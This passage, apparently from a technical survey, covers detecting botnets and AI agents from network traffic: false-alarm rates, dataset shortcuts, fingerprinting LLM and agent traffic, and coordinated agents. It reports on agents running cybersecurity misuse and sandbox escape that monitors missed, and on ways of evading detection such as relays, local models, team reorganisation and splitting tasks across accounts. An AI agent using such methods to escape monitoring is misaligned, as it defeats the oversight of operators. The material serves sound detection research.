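| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

A better detection rate hardly helps, since finding the last bot as well would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance. The base-rate fallacy here is judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its targets are.

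Small tests can't confirm the rates in the lower half of the table. A detector with an actual false-positive rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test on 10,000 innocent machines, yet it would raise 300 on the provider's network.

### A second, independent check

The provider could next check the 1,099 flagged computers for spam and scanning. If this check catches 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent computers, about 79 bots and 10 innocent computers remain flagged, and precision rises from 9% to 89%. However, the second check misses about 20 bots that the first had caught.

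The same calculation is simpler in odds. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a machine is a bot by D/F. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000. The first detector multiplies them by 990, which gives about 1 to 10, and the second multiplies them by 80, which gives about 8 to 1. Two independent checks as weak as the second would together multiply the odds by 6,400, more than the first does alone.

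Combining the two checks works only if they wrongly flag different innocent computers. Suppose most of the first detector's false alarms come from file-sharing programs, and 30% of those programs also look like scanners because they try many peers that no longer answer. Both checks then flag about 300 innocent computers, and precision is only 21%. Running the first detector again the next day adds even less, since a computer with an unusual but harmless program will probably look unusual again.

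### Analysts and their alarms

Many organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts decide which alarms are real. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at every one.

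Most of these alarms were benign triggers, where the tool correctly matched its rule but the activity was legitimate. The analysts distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened. In one centre, analysts noticed a flood of ICMP packets, which networks use for tests and error messages. They eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. A hired tester who uses Cobalt Strike would also cause a benign trigger.

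The distinction may explain a disagreement between studies. Security centre staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that whether people see them as a problem depends on what they count as a false positive. Both studies report the opinions of small groups, so they can't establish how common each kind of alarm is.

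Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022, along with the centre's reports on successful attacks. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, or roughly 2,700 to 15,000 for each of its nine staff, although from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically.

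| Kind of alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Attacks that failed | At least 27% |
| Alerts connected with successful attacks | 0.01% |

Even the 0.01% overstates the number of incidents. The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in this period, and one of them set off about 1,100 alerts. Nearly all of those alerts came after the attacker had taken over a server and begun scanning other machines and guessing their passwords.

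Failed attacks can make a detector look better in a paper than in use. A researcher would count an alert about a failed attack as correct because the traffic was malicious, but an analyst looking for compromised machines would have to dismiss it. Yang and colleagues know of no public test dataset that separates failed attacks and benign triggers from the rest. Their figures come from a research centre with an unusually open network, so figures elsewhere may differ.

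People who see mostly useless alarms may stop responding to real ones. In 2013 the American retailer Target lost customers' credit card data to malware that its new detection tool had detected. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also switched off the tool's function for deleting malware automatically. Most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business.

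Language models can take over some of the sorting, but they also raise false alarms. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models logs from Windows and Linux computers, covering 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The models' explanations of real attacks were mostly accurate, and several models did well at spotting stolen data. On the other tasks, they often reported harmless activity as an attack, particularly when it involved unusual names or many events. The experiment didn't cover network traffic, which would give a model less information.

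### How much of an overlay one observer sees

A network monitor also misses some attacks. At the Illinois centre, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks. Detecting a peer-to-peer botnet depends mainly on how many of the links between bots the observer can see.

Zeng, Yan and colleagues estimated this in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Infrastructure-Level Detection of Large-Scale Botnets*, using a model of the internet in the United States. They compared three kinds of vantage point. The first is an autonomous system, a network under one operator, such as an internet provider. The second is a point of presence, a physical site where a provider's network can be reached or where providers exchange traffic. The third, which they call a router rendezvous, is a group of routers in the same place.

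They placed 100,000 simulated bots across the country in proportion to the number of home computers in each state, and worked out the route of each connection from real routing tables. The bots formed one of three overlays:

- Kad is a version of Kademlia that file-sharing programs use. The researchers ran a real Kad program, aMule, inside a simulation of the botnet.
- Modified Chord is the design by Jelasity and Bilicki in which neighbouring bots share their long links.
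- In the simple ring, each bot has only two neighbours.

These results are for the busiest vantage point of each kind. A connected group is a set of bots that the observer can link to one another through a chain of recorded connections.

| Overlay | Vantage point | Links seen | Bots seen | Average links per visible bot | Largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kad | Autonomous system | 65% | 100,000 | 764 | 100,000 |
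| Kad | Point of presence | 54% | 100,000 | 630 | 100,000 |
| Kad | Router site | 69% | 100,000 | 805 | 100,000 |
| Modified Chord | Autonomous system | 64% | 80,620 | 2.8 | 36,532 |
| Modified Chord | Point of presence | 54% | 77,488 | 2.4 | 23,153 |
| Modified Chord | Router site | 69% | 88,913 | 2.7 | 35,943 |
| Simple ring | Autonomous system | 65% | 79,327 | 1.6 | 34 |
| Simple ring | Point of presence | 55% | 75,999 | 1.4 | 22 |
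| Simple ring | Router site | 69% | 88,161 | 1.6 | 33 |

An observer sees almost the same share of links in all three overlays, but that share is much more useful in some than in others. In the ring, every missing link cuts the chain, so an observer at the busiest autonomous system sees 79,327 bots in 14,522 separate fragments, and a fragment of five or six machines doesn't look like a botnet. Kad has so many links that all the bots stay connected even when a third of the links are missing.

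The difference between Kad and modified Chord is clearer for smaller observers. The tenth-ranked autonomous system saw only 5% of the Kad links, but these still joined 99,937 bots into one group. With modified Chord, it saw 13,900 bots in 4,305 fragments. An operator could therefore use modified Chord to hide from most providers, but the botnet would be slower and less resilient, and the largest provider might still notice it.

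Jelasity and Bilicki were more pessimistic about their own design. In their simulation, even the best-placed autonomous systems saw mostly fragments of two or three bots, and no fragment larger than 29 bots. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to geography, because the earlier study distributed bots by the size of each autonomous system. It also assumed that traffic takes the shortest path, which real providers often don't choose.

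Even the newer figures describe a best case, because the graphs contained no background traffic. The Kad result also depends on each bot opening connections to many others, about 585 a day judging by the number of links. A quieter version would leave fewer links for an observer who sees little of the traffic.

Zeng and colleagues prefer router sites to the other two vantage points, autonomous systems and points of presence. The operator of an autonomous system would have to combine records from many devices in different cities. Points of presence miss traffic that stays within one provider's network.

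### Samples, shared addresses and tunnels

A monitor may keep an incomplete record even of the traffic that passes it, because sampling misses most short connections and because shared addresses make many machines look like one.

Sampling most impairs detection of overlays that are already sparse. About 112,000 links of modified Chord were visible at the busiest autonomous system. If sampling missed half of these, about 56,000 would remain, fewer than the 66,650 visible at the second-ranked system without sampling. The largest connected group at the second-ranked system had only 8,729 bots, compared with 36,532 at the busiest. Sampling would also miss Kad links, but Kad has far more than it needs to stay connected.

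Shared addresses also make false alarms more common. If 500 customers share an address and a detector has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each customer's traffic, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. If 1 customer in 10,000 has a bot, only about 5% of such addresses include an infected customer. Most alarms about these addresses would be false, and blocking an address would cut off all 500 customers.

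A tunnel, such as a virtual private network (VPN), carries many connections inside one encrypted connection. It hides their destinations, their ports and where one connection ends and the next begins, but not the two ends of the tunnel or the timing and volume of its traffic. In the office example, if computer A used a VPN, the gateway would record one edge from A to the VPN server instead of edges to X and Y. A's five-minute check-ins might still be visible as small bursts of tunnel traffic when A was otherwise idle, but the gateway's records would no longer show the contact A shares with B and C. If B and C used the same VPN, the only convergence point in those records would be the VPN server.

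### Botnets pasted into recorded traffic

Detection rates and false-positive rates come from tests, so their reliability depends on the test data. *Challenges in Experimenting with Botnet Detection Systems* (Aviv and Haeberlen, 2011) describes an ideal test, in which researchers would run the detector live on university, home and company networks, with a list of the infected machines, and keep recordings for others to use. In practice, privacy concerns limit the sharing of recordings, and it is hard to tell which machines in them are infected.

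Many researchers therefore record bots separately and merge their traffic into a recording of an ordinary network, as Gu and colleagues did for BotMiner. They then know exactly which machines they added, but the two recordings may also come from different years, operating systems or network routes, and a detector can score well by recognising these differences instead of the bots. The researchers who tested disguised Cobalt Strike traffic dropped connection duration as a feature for this reason.

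Merging can also put bots on machines where they would never run. A program that places bot traffic at random addresses may assign it to a printer or a mail server. Real bots share a computer and its connection with the owner's programs, which can delay their check-ins, while bots in a laboratory usually don't share the machine with other programs. The researchers also decide how many bots to add, so the precision they measure depends on that choice as well as on the detector.

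The ordinary recording may already contain bots. Suppose it covers 10,000 machines, including 20 bots that nobody has noticed, and the researchers add 20 of their own. Two detectors could then get misleading scores:

| Detector | Added bots flagged | Hidden bots flagged | Innocent machines flagged | Measured precision | True precision | Measured detection rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
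| Recognises both kinds | 19 | 19 | 10 | 40% | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Recognises only added bots | 19 | 0 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 48% |

When researchers assume that a recording of network traffic contains no bots, a detector that misses all the bots hidden in it scores much better than one that finds them. If they also train on the recording, the detector learns to treat those bots as harmless. Cleaning the recording with an existing detector only partly solves the problem, because any bots it misses will count as false alarms when a better detector finds them.

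### Shortcuts in training and test data

If related traffic appears in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by memorizing details that would be useless on another network. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) calls such details shortcuts and gives the example of TCP timestamps, which can identify a mobile app in one dataset but fail once a device randomizes them. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) adds that if researchers record each app at a different time or under different network conditions, a classifier can learn those conditions instead of the app.

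TCP sequence numbers are another shortcut. Each connection's numbers start at a random value and increase as it sends data, so packets from the same connection have similar numbers. If a random split puts packets from one connection in both the training and test data, the classifier can match a test packet to its connection and copy the label.

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested five large models that learn from raw packets. Published accuracies for such models reached 98%. When the researchers kept all packets of a connection on the same side of the split between training and test data, the five models identified which of 120 websites a packet came from only 28 to 44% of the time. A simple classifier without pretraining did better.

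Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues randomized the fields that classifiers could use as shortcuts, including addresses, ports, sequence numbers and timestamps (*SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, 2025). Accuracy fell by 32 percentage points for ET-BERT and 25 for YaTC, two well-known models.

They also tested the claim that such models find patterns in the encrypted content itself. Given only encrypted content from ten websites, ET-BERT did about as well as guessing. YaTC did somewhat better, and it improved further when the researchers replaced every encrypted byte with the same value. The only information left was the length, so YaTC had probably been using that.

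Much of the data in this field isn't encrypted. Wickramasinghe and colleagues classed 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016, a popular collection of VPN and ordinary traffic, as unencrypted. For USTC-TFC2016, which contains malware traffic, the figure was 94.7%. Their program looked only for TLS and two related protocols, so it would have counted traffic encrypted in other ways as unencrypted, and the true figures may be lower.

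Keeping each connection entirely in either the training or the test data still leaves other shortcuts. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, varied how many source addresses appeared in both sets. Increasing the overlap from none to all of the addresses raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points, but by only about 8 points when they hid the addresses and ports from the classifier. In a separate test, they put all the connections opened by the same computer in the same set, and YaTC's score on the ISCXVPN dataset fell from 78% to 23%.

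Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) argue in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* that there is no single correct way to split traffic into training and test data. In a collection of 5G recordings, each recording contains one app, so a classifier can identify the app by recognising the recording. Their model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.57 when no recording appeared in both the training and test data. On a month of backbone traffic, separating the data by day or client made no difference, but testing only on servers absent from the training data lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.59.

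The table compares the drops. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the different classes.

| Retest | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 120 websites | Connections kept whole | Accuracy | Up to 98%, as published | 28–44% |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues, ET-BERT | Shortcut fields randomized | Accuracy | 91% | 59% |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues, YaTC | Shortcut fields randomized | Accuracy | 93% | 68% |
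| Yu and colleagues, YaTC on ISCXVPN | Initiating computers kept apart | Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Yu and colleagues, YaTC on USTC-TFC | Initiating computers kept apart | Macro-F1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Sharma and colleagues, 5G | Recordings kept apart | Macro-F1 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Sharma and colleagues, backbone | Servers kept apart | Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Some of these drops exaggerate the problem. Several apps in the 5G collection have only one or two recordings, so keeping training and test recordings separate can remove an app from the training data. In one split, the model had to recognise the game Roblox as a "metaverse" app after training on only one other app of that type, Zepeto. A drop can also come from a mismatch between training and test data. Yu and colleagues found that blanking the addresses only in the test data lowered the scores of YaTC and another model by 11 to 13 points,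 but blanking them in the training data too reversed almost all of the drop.

Sharma and colleagues propose a quick check before training, which is to test how well a simple classifier predicts the label from a single identifier, such as the server address or the name of the recording. In the 5G data, the recording name alone scored 0.98 with a random split. It scored zero when no recording appeared in both the training and test sets, which confirmed that this split had removed the shortcut.

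Most of these studies are about recognising apps and websites, but botnet detectors face the same risk. If traffic from one botnet appears in both the training and test data, a high score doesn't show that the detector would find another botnet. For example, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a classifier that missed nearly all the bots in other recordings.

Splitting training and test data carefully doesn't fix a dataset whose malware and harmless traffic come from different sources. On USTC-TFC2016, all five models that Zhao and colleagues retested distinguished malware from harmless traffic at least 97% of the time, even when no connection was divided between the training and test data. But Sharma and colleagues rejected this dataset because its harmless traffic came from a traffic simulator and its malware traffic from real networks. A model could get a near-perfect score by recognising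 the simulator.

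## What encrypted AI agent traffic reveals

An AI agent's traffic changes with its task, unlike that of an idle bot, which repeats the same short exchange with its server. The agent alternates between calls to a language model and to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Researchers have used the sizes and timing of these exchanges to work out which agent a person is using and what kind of task it is doing.

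### Why planning, tools and streamed replies leave a pattern

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents' traffic on the machines where the agents ran and matched it to the agents' logs. When the coding agent Claude Code answered a question, bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step. The traffic that followed depended on the tool. Claude Code leaves web searches to the model's provider, so most of the traffic during a search went to that provider. To read a page, Claude Code itself looked up the site's address and downloaded the page, which created new connections.

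Other agents run entirely on a provider's servers, and an observer near the user sees only the connection to the provider. Tool calls then show up as pauses and bursts. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, give six examples from ChatGPT:

| Task | Visible pattern |
|---|---|
| Searching the web and summarising the results | One burst for the search and another for the summary |
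| Drawing a diagram | A text description, one call to a slow outside service, a long pause, then several requests from the browser |
| Searching the scientific literature | A quick call followed by a long stream of text |
| Writing and running code | A long exchange in many steps |
| Generating an image | A text description, a wait, then a large burst |
| Answering in text only | A fairly even flow |

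The model's text also leaves a pattern in the traffic. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services send each token as soon as it is ready. Packet sizes can then reflect word lengths, and the gaps between packets reflect the model's speed. Zhang and colleagues note that large providers now combine neighbouring tokens and pad the packets, which makes the words hard to reconstruct. These measures do not remove the long pauses for tools.

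In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how much streaming reveals by sending 60 prompts, 100 times each, to each of ten language models. A classifier identified the right model about 96% of the time on prompts that were not in its training data, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 94% using only measurements of bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, but 30% using only the total amount of data in each direction.

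Some of that accuracy may come from the server software. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any one model, but there were eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this burst could be an end marker or another fixed record. A provider could change such a record without changing the model, and the fingerprint would stop working.

The kind of prompt was harder to recognise. With the model held fixed, the classifier used the reply's traffic to identify which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It most often confused coding with mathematics, both of which tend to produce answers in several steps.

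### AgentPrint and fifty versions of ChatGPT

Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify which customized version of ChatGPT a person was using. OpenAI calls these versions GPTs. Anyone can make one by adding instructions, files and tools to the standard chatbot, and by October 2024 users had created more than 755,000. The researchers chose 50 of the most popular, leaving out duplicates and any that used no tools.

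The AgentPrint researchers asked each agent what it could do and had it write prompts that would use those functions. They refined the prompts, sent them through an automated browser, and recorded 7,311 conversations, or about 146 per agent. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers per conversation. A neural network then learns each agent's pattern from these numbers.

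These are the F1 scores, averaged over the 50 agents:

| Traffic the observer sees | Only the 50 known agents | Other agents included |
|---|---|---|
| The connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All connections during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The other connections helped because some agents send users to particular outside websites. AgentPrint recognised agents with unusual tools most easily, but often confused those that mostly wrote text.

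The prompts made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. An email-writing agent asked a health question gives a plain text reply that could come from almost any chatbot, and the researchers designed their prompts to avoid such conversations. They also discarded text-only replies shorter than 500 characters. But they made the task harder by giving similar agents identical prompts.

Unknown agents would be far more common in practice than they were in the data. The researchers recorded only 428 conversations with agents outside the set of 50, about 6% of the total. According to their usage figures from late 2024, the 50 agents accounted for roughly 28% of all conversations with GPTs. Most real conversations would therefore have been with agents that AgentPrint had never seen, and it could have mistaken any of these for one of the 50.

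AgentPrint can also recognise what an agent is doing, such as generating an image or analysing a document. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.924 for five behaviours in its main text and 0.889 in its appendix.

The list of agents a person uses may in turn reveal their occupation. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 volunteers which agents they preferred, matched those agents to work activities, and ranked 12 occupational groups for each volunteer. The right group was among the top three for 69% of volunteers, compared with 25% for three random guesses. This test didn't use the volunteers' actual traffic.

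### Recognising the steps of a task

Agents that run on a user's own computer expose more of their work. Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 runs of these agents on 20 tasks in five scenarios, such as answering general questions and operating applications. They then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods with the addresses hidden.

The best method recognised the scenario 73% of the time and the worst 43%. Always naming the most common scenario would be right about a third of the time. When a run involved assessing scientific evidence, the methods mislabelled it as general question answering 35% of the time, because both tasks involve searching, reasoning and writing an answer.

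Most of the useful evidence was in the traffic to the language model. When Li and colleagues retrained eight of the methods on that traffic alone, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points, whereas it fell by 4.3 points when they used only the other traffic. An observer who sees only the connection to the model provider may therefore lose very little accuracy.

Single steps were harder to identify. The researchers used a language model to sort the steps into 47 groups, and eight methods identified the right group 36% to 46% of the time. A quarter of the steps in the test were searches, so calling every step a search would have scored 25%.

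One of the five scenarios was cybersecurity misuse. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at separating misuse from legitimate work, but labelling every run legitimate would also have scored 90%, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious. Seven methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four of them caught nearly every attack on a website, which involves scanning and unusual requests. They caught no cases of writing malicious code or trying to escape a restricted environment, both of which look much like ordinary programming.

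Deep Fingerprinting, a method designed to recognise websites, did much better, finding 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagging two legitimate ones. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were malicious, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The attacks also ran in isolated containers, so the classifiers may have learned some features of the test environment.

### Teams of agents on one task

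In their September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task and exchange results. Teams of two to five agents worked on 150 tasks, 15 from each of ten types, including bug fixing, contract analysis, clinical reasoning and debate. The teams used two topologies, or patterns of who communicates with whom. Every agent could message every other in the fully connected topology, while a central planner handled all communication in the star topology.

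The simulated observer saw only the agents' traffic to the language model, so any evidence of the team's structure was indirect. A classifier used 247 measurements of this traffic to identify which of ten types of task the agents were doing, and the researchers tested it on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for the ten types, of 10%.

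| What the observer uses | Fully connected | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, all measurements | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| All agents, without sizes and volumes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| One agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |

The size of the agents' requests to the model was the most useful measurement for both topologies. Padding every message to the same size would hide it, but the order and timing of the messages would still reveal the task type more than half the time.

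The figures for one agent matter most when an observer can see only part of a team's traffic. If the agents work from different networks, the operator of one network may still see enough to guess what the whole team is doing.

The classifier was 83% accurate when trained and tested on the same team topology, but only 52% accurate when trained on one topology and tested on the other. An operator could therefore make an existing classifier much less reliable by reorganising the team, although 52% is still about five times the accuracy of random guessing.

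Every run in the test belonged to one of the ten types, so the classifier never had to recognise a task of any other type. All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own server, and their traffic didn't cross the internet. Because the agents shared one model, differences between models can't explain the results. But a real team of agents might use several models, each with its own streaming pattern, and the classifier would have to separate those patterns from the effects of the task.

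The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its abstract reports 2,838 successful runs, while its methods section reports 4,070, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 90.7% for recognising tasks, but the highest in the results is 86.0%. It is therefore unclear which runs the results cover.

### Workflows that pass between agents

Dangol's June 2026 study examines the traffic between agents, which the benchmark hid. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol that lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. Dangol combined the protocol's official sample agents into nine classes of workflow. Each class had three versions with different combinations of agents, and the agents called real OpenAI and Google models. The corpus contains 270 recorded workflows, an average of ten per version.

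Using only endpoints, times, sizes and directions, a classifier identified the correct class 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was 37% with the first 30% of a workflow's messages and reached the full 67% with the first 40%. Accuracy barely depended on the details of streaming. It fell by only one percentage point when Dangol merged each streamed reply into a single observation, which shrank the average workflow from 376 messages to 11.

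The classifier had learned to recognise particular workflows rather than their purpose. It could identify the exact version, out of 27, as accurately as it could identify the class. When Dangol left one version out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy fell to 18%. For seven of the nine classes, the classifier got every workflow of the missing version wrong, even though it had trained on two other versions of the same class.

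An observer who watches a company for months might therefore learn to recognise a routine that its agents repeat every week. But the observer would probably not recognise a new combination of agents, even if it served the same purpose.

Early recognition could let an observer interfere before a workflow finishes. Dangol measures the advantage with a capture ratio:

κ = (J_observer − J_random) / (J_perfect − J_random)

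Here J is the number of target workflows an observer finds in a limited number of attempts, whether choosing by traffic, at random or with perfect knowledge. Suppose the observer can interfere with 30 of the 270 workflows and wants the 30 that belong to one class. An observer choosing at random would find about 3 of them. The measured ratio of 0.63 corresponds to finding about 20, and the ratio of 0.41 from the first fifth of each workflow corresponds to about 14.

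Dangol also built a test in which an observer used the opening of a workflow to predict which item an agent would bid for, then bid on it first. The observer won essentially every round, while a competitor who guessed won 17%. This was a closed experiment with artificial workflows designed to have different openings, so real workflows would probably be harder to predict.

Agents were harder to recognise in this way than microservices, the small programs that make up many large online services. Each microservice does one job and calls others over a network. Dangol applied the same method to records of these calls from a production system, again with nine classes. Accuracy was 92% for the microservices and 66% for the agents. With only the first tenth of the calls, it was 87% for the microservices and 37% for the agents. Both repeat structured sequences of requests, but microservices seem to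 do so more consistently.

Dangol therefore attributes the added risk to who can see the traffic and what they can do with it. Microservice calls usually stay inside one operator's system, but agents may contact other companies across the public internet. An outsider who recognises the workflow could act on it before the agents finish.

### Behavioural twins

In each of these studies, the traffic was already known to come from agents, and the classifier only had to identify which agent, task or workflow produced it. An analyst monitoring an office network would first need to separate agent traffic from that of browsers, update programs and scripts.

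Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that the structure of a program's activity can't settle this question by itself. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first set, β, covers behaviour, such as which processes the program starts and the number and timing of its connections. The second set, ι, covers identity, meaning the names and addresses that show what the software is and which services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same β but a different ι.

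Suppose an AI agent contacts a language model every five seconds and runs a command after each reply, and an ordinary script does the same with an online catalogue of software packages. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, because their behaviour is the same. It either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary script.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the argument is trivially true of exact twins. How much it matters depends on how closely ordinary programs resemble agents. They tested this on a Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents, three other pieces of AI software and nine harmless workloads, three of which were exact twins of agents. They compared three detectors. The first flagged any script or similar program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell, a program that runs typed commands. The second applied the same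 test to every program. The third, their own Agent Detector, also checked whether the remote service was a known AI service.

These are the cases that each detector flagged in most of its five runs:

| Test case | Script rule | Broader rule | Agent Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (12) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Behavioural twins (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Other harmless workloads (6) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged every twin. They also flagged npm install, a routine command that downloads software packages and runs their setup scripts. Among the laptop's everyday software, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop. Neither rule caught an agent whose model ran on the same computer or one that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

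Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Canale and Soulis had already fixed two faults that earlier versions showed on the same test cases, and because two of the 12 agents were detected in only three of the five runs. The experiment is stronger evidence against simple behavioural rules than for the accuracy of any particular detector.

Streamed replies might also have distinguished the artificial agents from their twins, but the agents contacted the model providers with invalid keys and received error messages instead. Canale and Soulis accept that a better behavioural detector might use the rhythm of streaming, or the delay between the end of a reply and the agent's next command. They leave testing such a detector on real agents and real automation to future work.

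Even a reliable sign of streaming would show only that a program uses a language model. An ordinary chat program receives streamed replies too, but a person reads them and decides what to do. To identify an agent, an analyst also needs evidence that the program acts on the replies. Agent Detector checks for a command shell, which a monitor at the office gateway can't detect. The monitor might record the program downloading a web page after each reply, but it couldn't determine whether the program or its user had chosen the page.

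### Identifying the remote service

An observer can tell the two scripts in the example apart by the address each one contacts, because one contacts a language model and the other a package catalogue. Agent Detector uses a list of 184 entries for AI services. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its model service uses, so a connection to that range is strong evidence that a program is calling one of its models.

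Many other providers use content-delivery networks, so an address alone doesn't identify the service. For these, Agent Detector has to rely on the computer's temporary record of recent domain lookups. Canale and Soulis tested this with agents that kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, Groq or OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. The OpenAI connection was identifiable for at most 55 seconds, and the other three for two to five minutes. All the connections stayed open for the full six minutes of the test, but they could no longer be identified once the record linking each address to a domain name expired.

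A monitor on the network has a similar problem. It can keep its own log of domain lookups for longer, but if clients encrypt both their lookups and the site names in their connections, it may see only a shared address.

A relay hides the service more completely by accepting an agent's requests at its own address and forwarding them to a model provider. Agent Detector missed an agent that used a relay not on its list. The behavioural rules caught this agent, but they would have caught a harmless agent that behaved the same way just as easily. An agent whose model runs on the same computer may not contact an outside model provider.

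A few companies also serve most of the tools that agents use. In Dangol's survey, three companies served 75% of the public endpoints and ten served 92%. Two agents that both connect to Cloudflare, the largest of these companies, may be using the same tool, two unrelated tools, or an ordinary website.

Cloudflare serves 42% of the 1,424 endpoints, so contact with Cloudflare by two agents is much weaker evidence that they are working together than contact with the same endpoint. Suppose two unrelated agents each use five endpoints chosen at random. The chance that they share at least one endpoint is about 1.7%. The chance that a given agent uses at least one endpoint served by Cloudflare is 1 − 0.58⁵, or 93%, so the chance that both agents do is 87%.

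| What the observer can identify | Chance that two unrelated agents share it |
|---|---|
| The exact endpoint | 1.7% |
| Cloudflare as the hosting company | 87% |

Real agents don't choose tools at random, and a few popular tools probably receive much of the traffic, so unrelated agents would share exact endpoints more often than this. Dangol also counted endpoints rather than connections, and the registry changes quickly. Even so, two agents that both use an obscure tool are much more likely to be related than two that both use Cloudflare. An office monitor often can't tell these cases apart, but Cloudflare can because it needs each connection's endpoint to deliver it.

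## Coordinated agents whose requests are each harmless

Two AI agents that contact the same obscure tool may be related, but this doesn't show that they are doing harm. Reading their requests may not show it either, because a group can divide a harmful task, such as searching a company's online service for weaknesses, into thousands of small requests that any customer might make. The evidence of harm is then in how the requests fit together.

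Ten accounts might each request 100 of the 1,000 pages on a website. If each account picks its pages at random and independently, the ten will together see about 651 different pages, rarely over 30 more or fewer. If an operator instead shuffles the list of pages and deals out 100 to each account, the accounts will together see all 1,000. Each account's choices still look random, so an analyst who examines one account at a time can't tell the two cases apart. Counting the pages that all ten accounts cover together makes the difference obvious.

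### How weak evidence adds up

Coordination may also change every member's behaviour slightly. Suppose it lengthens the gaps between requests by 0.1 standard deviations, a tenth of their usual variation. An analyst can average n gaps and call the group coordinated if the average is closer to the one expected of coordinated groups than to the one expected of innocent groups. If both kinds of group are equally common and the gaps follow a bell curve, the analyst is right with probability

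Φ(0.1 × √n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For one gap, this is Φ(0.05), or 52%, barely better than a coin toss. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of n. With 900 independent gaps, the shift is three times as large as that variation, and accuracy reaches Φ(1.5), or 93%.

| Observations | Accuracy if they are independent | Accuracy if each pair has a correlation of 0.01 |
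|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 69% | 64% |
| 400 | 84% | 67% |
| 900 | 93% | 68% |
| 2,500 | 99.4% | 69% |

Even a tiny correlation between observations limits how much can be learned by collecting more of them, because the variation they share never averages out. With a correlation of 0.01, any number of observations gives no more information than 100 independent ones. Traffic to a single service is often correlated, since a busy server delays all its users at once. Comparing the group with innocent users at the same moment removes some of this shared variation.

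An accuracy of 93% also means flagging 7% of innocent groups. A stricter threshold that flags only 1% of them would catch 75% of the coordinated groups.

The analyst must also know which observations belong together. If the 900 gaps come from 30 accounts with 30 gaps each, the analyst can reach only 61% accuracy from one account alone. If the analyst mistakenly adds 120 innocent accounts to the 30, the average shift falls to a fifth, and accuracy drops from 93% to 75% despite five times as much data. Trying many groupings doesn't solve the problem, because some innocent groups will look suspicious by chance.

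### The limit on any detector

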